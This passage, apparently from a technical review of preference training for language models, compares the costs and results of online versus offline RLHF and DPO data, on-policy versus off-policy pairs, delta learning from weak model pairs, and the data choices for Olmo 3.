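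Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (later retitled *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*), propose processing each label only once. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which in practice means training only the last layer of a language model. In simplified form, the weights $\theta$ change after each label by

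$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta H_t^{-1}\big(\sigma(z_t\cdot\theta_t)-y_t\big)z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and $y_t$ is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the prediction error. The matrix $H_t$ summarises what earlier comparisons have already measured, so a new label causes only a small change in a direction with many previous labels.

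When the method also chooses which pairs to label, the total computation for $T$ labels grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2\log T$. Storage doesn't grow with $T$, although the matrix $H_t$ has about 17 million entries for a last layer with 4,096 inputs. The error guarantee is of the same order as the slower method's. However, developers normally train all the layers of a reward model, and once the features change, $H_t$ no longer describes the old labels accurately.

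### What 200,000 offline or 20,000 online labels cost

The following comparison assumes that 20,000 online labels produce as good a policy as 200,000 offline ones, as in the DeepMind experiment. It uses invented prices of $0.005 to generate and score a response and $0.01 to train a model on a pair.

The offline developer runs DPO once on 200,000 existing pairs, so training costs $2,000. The online developer generates 32 responses for each label, as DeepMind did, for a total of $3,200. It also trains the policy on three pairs for each label and the reward model on one, which adds $800 in total. Computing therefore costs the online developer $4,000, twice what the offline developer pays.

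If $p$ is the price of a label, the two methods cost the same when

$$200{,}000p+2{,}000=20{,}000p+4{,}000,$$

which gives a break-even price of about 1.1 cents.

| Price of a label | Offline total | Online total |
|---|---|---|
| $1, for example from a person | $202,000 | $24,000 |
| $0.10 | $22,000 | $6,000 |
| $0.011 | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| $0.001, for example from a cheap AI judge | $2,200 | $4,020 |

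The break-even price rises to 18 cents if online training only halves the number of labels, and to 17 cents if long responses make generation ten times as expensive. Both are still well below a dollar. If the offline developer also has to generate the 400,000 responses, the computing costs are equal and online training is cheaper at any label price.

A cheap AI judge changes which online method makes sense. At $0.001 a label, plain online DPO with two responses per pair could use 200,000 fresh labels for about $4,200, almost the same as the cost of choosing 20,000 labels carefully. When labels are nearly free, generating 32 responses for each one is probably a waste, and AERO's higher GPU use compared with online DPO supports this. Offline training is still the cheapest at this price, but adding more offline labels may not be enough to match the online policy's quality.

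### Waiting for people and replacing the model

The comparison leaves out the cost of GPUs sitting idle while people label the data. Eight GPUs at $3 an hour each cost $576 a day. Ten batches of human labels that take two days each would add about $11,500, which is small compared with the saving. But if each batch of 64 took a day, 313 batches would add about $180,000 and remove the whole saving. The developer could use the GPUs for other work in the meantime, or keep training against the current reward model and accept that its labels are getting older.

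Each new checkpoint may also need safety tests before annotators or users can talk to it. If these tests cost $2,000 per checkpoint, ten rounds would add $20,000 and 313 rounds would add $626,000. Such costs favour a few large rounds of human labelling, with a reward model scoring fresh responses in between.

When the developer replaces the base model, labels on the old model's responses become off-policy for the new one. A fixed dataset may lose less of its value because it was already off-policy for most models. But at $1 per label, reusing the offline dataset would not become cheaper than collecting 20,000 new online labels for every model until the tenth model, even if the dataset worked equally well each time.

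Old labels can still give a new model a better starting point. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) begins with offline DPO on existing data, then adds online rounds with new labels. A developer could likewise train first on the previous model's labels and collect new labels only for responses that the new model writes.

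## When responses from other models work as well or better

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun and colleagues compared a first round of DPO on a model's own responses with a first round on other models' responses. Only one of the five models they tested did better with its own.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, written by several models. The best response was paired with one of the other three, chosen at random. For the on-policy pairs, the model being trained wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets; it has only 0.4 billion parameters. Each model then had a second round of training on pairs from either source, and wrote new responses if that round was on-policy. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

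| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
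| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through preference training before the experiment, and its own responses were the better choice in both rounds. The other four models had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on off-policy pairs first and its own responses second, but only 22.2% in the reverse order. After two rounds on its own responses, it scored lower than after a single off-policy round.

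The results for the three weakest models are much less certain. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, and many of the differences are about that size. Off-policy pairs still did better in all nine comparisons for these models, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

Part of Zephyr's gain may come from a change of style. The starting model filled the gap in "She was wearing a ____ dress" with "Red". After an off-policy round and an on-policy one, it listed ten kinds of dress with a sentence about each. The length adjustment corrects for some of this, but an AI judge may still rate thorough-looking lists higher than the user would.

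### Diverse responses first, better responses later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, the model rarely writes anything the judge rates highly, so it needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, the model can write highly rated responses, and it gains more from comparisons between good ones.

To separate these properties from the source of the responses, they made another set of pairs for Zephyr, using responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons, a random one of these responses beat UltraFeedback's winning response 58.8% of the time, after adjusting for length. But both responses in each pair came from one model, so they were less varied than UltraFeedback's.

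| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Zephyr's gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

In the first round, the Llama pairs helped about as little as Zephyr's own, even though the Llama pairs were off-policy and of higher quality than UltraFeedback's. So neither being off-policy nor response quality explains UltraFeedback's large early gain.

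Diversity is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The experiment measures diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to the two responses in a pair, but two completely different responses can be equally likely. The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair probably also differ more in quality, because one is the best of four and the other is chosen at random from the remaining three. That difference in quality could explain the early gain.

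The second column has a different problem, which is that Zephyr apparently trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs twice, while the other two sources were new to it. When Zephyr trained on its own responses first and UltraFeedback second, UltraFeedback added 8.5 points instead of 3.0. Repetition can't explain the Llama results, though. UltraFeedback was also new to Llama after an on-policy round, but it added only 2.3 points, compared with 10.5 for a second round on Llama's own responses.

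### A test for choosing the source

Before each round, a developer can check whether the judge prefers the current model's responses or those in the off-policy dataset. Sun and colleagues propose taking two responses from each for every prompt in a sample, then having the judge compare each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's. If the dataset's responses win more often, the next round uses the dataset. Otherwise, it uses the model's own responses.

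The table works through three prompts with invented quality scores, before and after a round of training. The judge always picks the higher score.

| Prompt | Dataset's responses | Model's responses before | Model's wins before | Model's responses after | Model's wins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 and 5 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 0 of 4 | 2 and 4 | 1 of 4 |
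| 3 | 5 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 and 6 | 3 of 4 |

The model wins 3 of 12 comparisons before training, so it should train on the dataset. After that training, it wins 7 of 12, so it should switch to training on its own responses.

The justification treats each source of responses as a ranking, with the responses it is more likely to write ranked higher, and compares how well each ranking agrees with the judge. A model nearly always assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the dataset's, so its ranking agrees with the judge when one of its own responses wins. If the dataset's source ranks the same responses the opposite way, the source whose responses win more often has the ranking that agrees more with the judge.

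This means the test measures only which source writes better responses on average. It leaves out diversity, which matters early on according to the theory.

The test did well in practice. Llama won 62% of comparisons at the start and 66–69% after one round, so the test always chose Llama's own responses. Zephyr's share rose from 40% to 66% after the off-policy round, which correctly signalled the switch to Zephyr's own responses. Phi-2 and Pythia never won more than 26%, and Qwen never won more than 47%. (One caption in the paper defines the score as the dataset's share of wins, which contradicts the algorithm and the results.) With DPO, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though this is less impressive because nine of the cases involve the three weakest models, for which the answer was always the dataset.

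The test's mistake came after Zephyr had trained on its own responses. Its new responses won 58% of comparisons with the dataset's, but another round of training on its own responses added 5.5 points, while training on the dataset added 8.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the dataset's only 46% of the time. That comparison was harder because it apparently used only the dataset's winning responses. Even so, the test can't be more reliable than its judge, and a small judge such as PairRM may have overrated Zephyr's responses.

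The SLiC loss produced a worse failure. After an off-policy round, Llama won 66% of comparisons, but a round on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, whereas a second off-policy round would have left it at 28.2%. The paper reports a smaller drop because it measures from the original model. DPO did not cause a similar collapse from the same starting point, so the loss is probably responsible. The test picked the better source in the other eight SLiC cases, though in one of them the two sources differed by only a tenth of a point.

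Running the test on 2,000 prompts requires 8,000 judgments, which is easy for a small AI judge but would cost $8,000 at a dollar per judgment. Two hundred prompts would usually be enough to distinguish a 40% share from a 50% share.

### Learning from the gap between two weak responses

If learning depends on the quality gap within a pair, neither response has to be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from two responses that are both worse than its own, as long as the preferred one is better than the other in some useful way. Training on that difference can make the model better in that respect than either response.

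They first tested this on an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9. Supervised training on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced it to 1.1, and pairing responses with three headings each left it almost unchanged at 6.1. This is strong evidence that DPO learns from the difference between the paired responses, and it shows that DPO can overshoot greatly.

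The main experiment used the SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The original data, described in *Tulu 3* (2024), cover 271,000 prompts. The responses came from a pool that includes models with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced each pair of responses with one from a small model and one from an even smaller model of the same family. They always labelled the larger model's response as better, without using a judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

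| Preference data | Average of the model writing the preferred responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | Several models | 63.0 |

The best of the weak pairs worked as well as the original data, whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. GPT-4o's judgments matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and replacing the labels with those judgments gave an average of 62.9. A developer could therefore do without purchased labels for this purpose.

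Geng and colleagues also analyse a much simpler model, a vector of weights that sorts inputs into two classes. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, the accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ trains to prefer the answers of a better teacher, with cosine $\alpha_c$, to those of a worse one, with cosine $\alpha_r$. On average this moves the student along the difference between the teachers' vectors (scaled to length one). A small step improves the student if

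$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,s>0,$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero.

Suppose the cosines are 0.6 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. Then the student is right 70.5% of the time, and the teachers 59.7% and 53.2%. If all their errors are perpendicular, the left-hand side is 0.128, so the student can learn from the two weaker teachers. But the best step raises its accuracy only to 70.8%. A step a little over twice as long cancels the gain, and training indefinitely would lower it to 54.6%. The stopping point matters because a useful difference between two weak teachers still contains a lot of their errors.

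### When the gap is not enough

In their experiments with real models, Geng and colleagues paired Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes in all 21 possible ways and had GPT-4o rate samples of their responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response also stopped mattering much once it reached the level of the model being trained.

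Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model, while the rejected ones came from the 32-billion model in one dataset and the 14-billion model in the other. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are far better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. Tang and colleagues similarly found that their SFT model learned little from pairs in which a much stronger policy had written both responses. The distance between the pair and the policy still matters, even for a method designed to ignore it.

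The gap alone also can't explain why Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained so much from its own responses. Training on them raised its AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, while UltraFeedback pairs, which probably had the wider gap, added 3.1. Geng and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback that excluded responses from models near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its AlpacaEval score rose only from 24.9 to 26.3, whereas the score of Tulu's SFT model rose from 12.2 to 36.1 after training on the best weak pairs. Both studies therefore suggest that outside pairs can help a capable model a lot when it is fresh from supervised fine-tuning, but much less once it has had preference training.

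In a half-on-policy version of the method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2, and supervised training on the 8B model's own responses lowered it to 62.7.

Recent results suggest that one pair of models is often not enough. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), five such pairs raised the average score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by only 0.55 points, while the preference mix built for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 raised it by 3.18. One of the five paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one and gained 0.17 points. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, that pair added 0.32 points and the mix added 3.83. The paper rules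 out a mismatch between model and dataset as the reason. Since the mix draws on more sources, this supports the view that diversity matters as well as the gap between the paired models, though the models being trained were much smaller than Tulu and were already instruction-tuned.

### Preference data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning at full scale for its open Olmo 3 models. For the reasoning version, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a dataset of 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a rejected one from the 0.6-billion version. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Further supervised training on the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

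The larger Qwen3, which wrote the preferred responses, averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so those responses were not weak in the sense that Geng and colleagues meant. The developers suspect that they were worse than the responses the model had already seen in supervised training. With DPO, the model could still learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses after imitating the preferred ones had stopped helping.

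For the ordinary chat version, they compared several ways of building the pairs. The next table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (development SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer response models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weaker models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the loser | 57.4 |
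| Large Qwen3 over small Qwen3 | 57.6 |
| Both of the previous two kinds of pair | 60.4 |

Switching to better response models and a better judge gave no improvement at first. The developers think the new models were all so good that the preferred and rejected responses hardly differed, and deliberately adding bad responses fixed the problem. Pairs sampled from a single strong policy could easily have the same weakness. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, for example, most pairs compared one refusal with another.

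Combining the two kinds of pair gave the best average score, but about two-thirds of its 2.8-point lead over the Qwen3 pairs came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics benchmark could improve with more. The developers therefore chose the dataset size by experiment, as they would a learning rate.

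These experiments show how to build good off-policy pairs. They don't compare those pairs with new judgments on the model's own responses, so they leave open how much a developer would gain from fresh sampling instead.

### Starting with outside responses and then switching

*Olmo 3* does test on-policy training after DPO on the Qwen3 pairs, using reinforcement learning on the model's own responses with rewards from automatic checkers and an AI judge. The SFT model averaged 70.1. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. The model trained with both also had more training, and each figure comes from a single evaluation run. But the order matches the one that worked best for Zephyr, with other models' responses first and the model's own afterwards.

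The four-response example shows why switching can help. On-policy sampling needed about 1,320 draws to produce the best response, C, forty times. C makes up a quarter of a dataset drawn evenly from the four responses, so forty appearances take 160 draws. The plan with the fewest draws, about 137, uses the dataset for the first thirty appearances and on-policy sampling for the last ten, when the policy generates C more than a quarter of the time. Most of the reduction from 1,320 draws comes from starting with the dataset, and the switch removes only about 23 more.

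*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and Saha, 2024) gives theoretical guarantees for a method that combines offline preferences with online exploration. The method, which is different from HyPO despite the similar name, needs less coverage from the offline data than a purely offline method and fewer new labels than a purely online one. The paper also proves matching lower bounds, so no method can do substantially better under its assumptions. Like other coverage bounds, these guarantees don't establish how many labels the method would save for a particular language model.

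### Which conditions favour which data

The choice depends on several conditions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. For example, a developer with a weak SFT model and expensive labels might begin with existing pairs and save new labels for a later on-policy round.

| Condition | What it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model usually loses to the available outside responses | Outside pairs first, then the model's own if it starts to win | Zephyr reached 33.3% this way and 19.2% with only its own responses, according to Sun and colleagues; results for three weaker models are less clear |
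| The starting model usually beats the outside responses | The model's own responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 34.0% with its own and 27.7% with outside pairs |
| Good responses almost never appear in the model's samples | Outside responses that include them, or deliberate exploration | Mostly coverage theory and small examples |
| Good responses are uncommon but do appear | Fresh samples throughout training | Length tasks by Tajwar and colleagues |
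| Good responses are already common | Whichever data are cheaper | Tajwar and colleagues found little benefit from fresher samples in this case |
| A strong judge is available | New labels on the model's own responses | Online DPO lost most of its lead on summaries when Guo and colleagues used a smaller judge |
| No suitable judge is available | A larger model's responses over a smaller one's | Matched the Tulu 3 data without a judge, according to Geng and colleagues, but did poorly on two small models in later work |
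| The model's samples are nearly alike | Pairs with a clearer contrast, for example with a weaker model's response as the loser | Data comparisons in *Olmo 3* and the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues |
| Each label costs about a dollar | A small number of labels on current responses | The cost estimate above, which relies on savings measured with simulated labels |
| Labels are almost free | Plain online DPO, or existing pairs if computing is the main expense | The same cost estimate |
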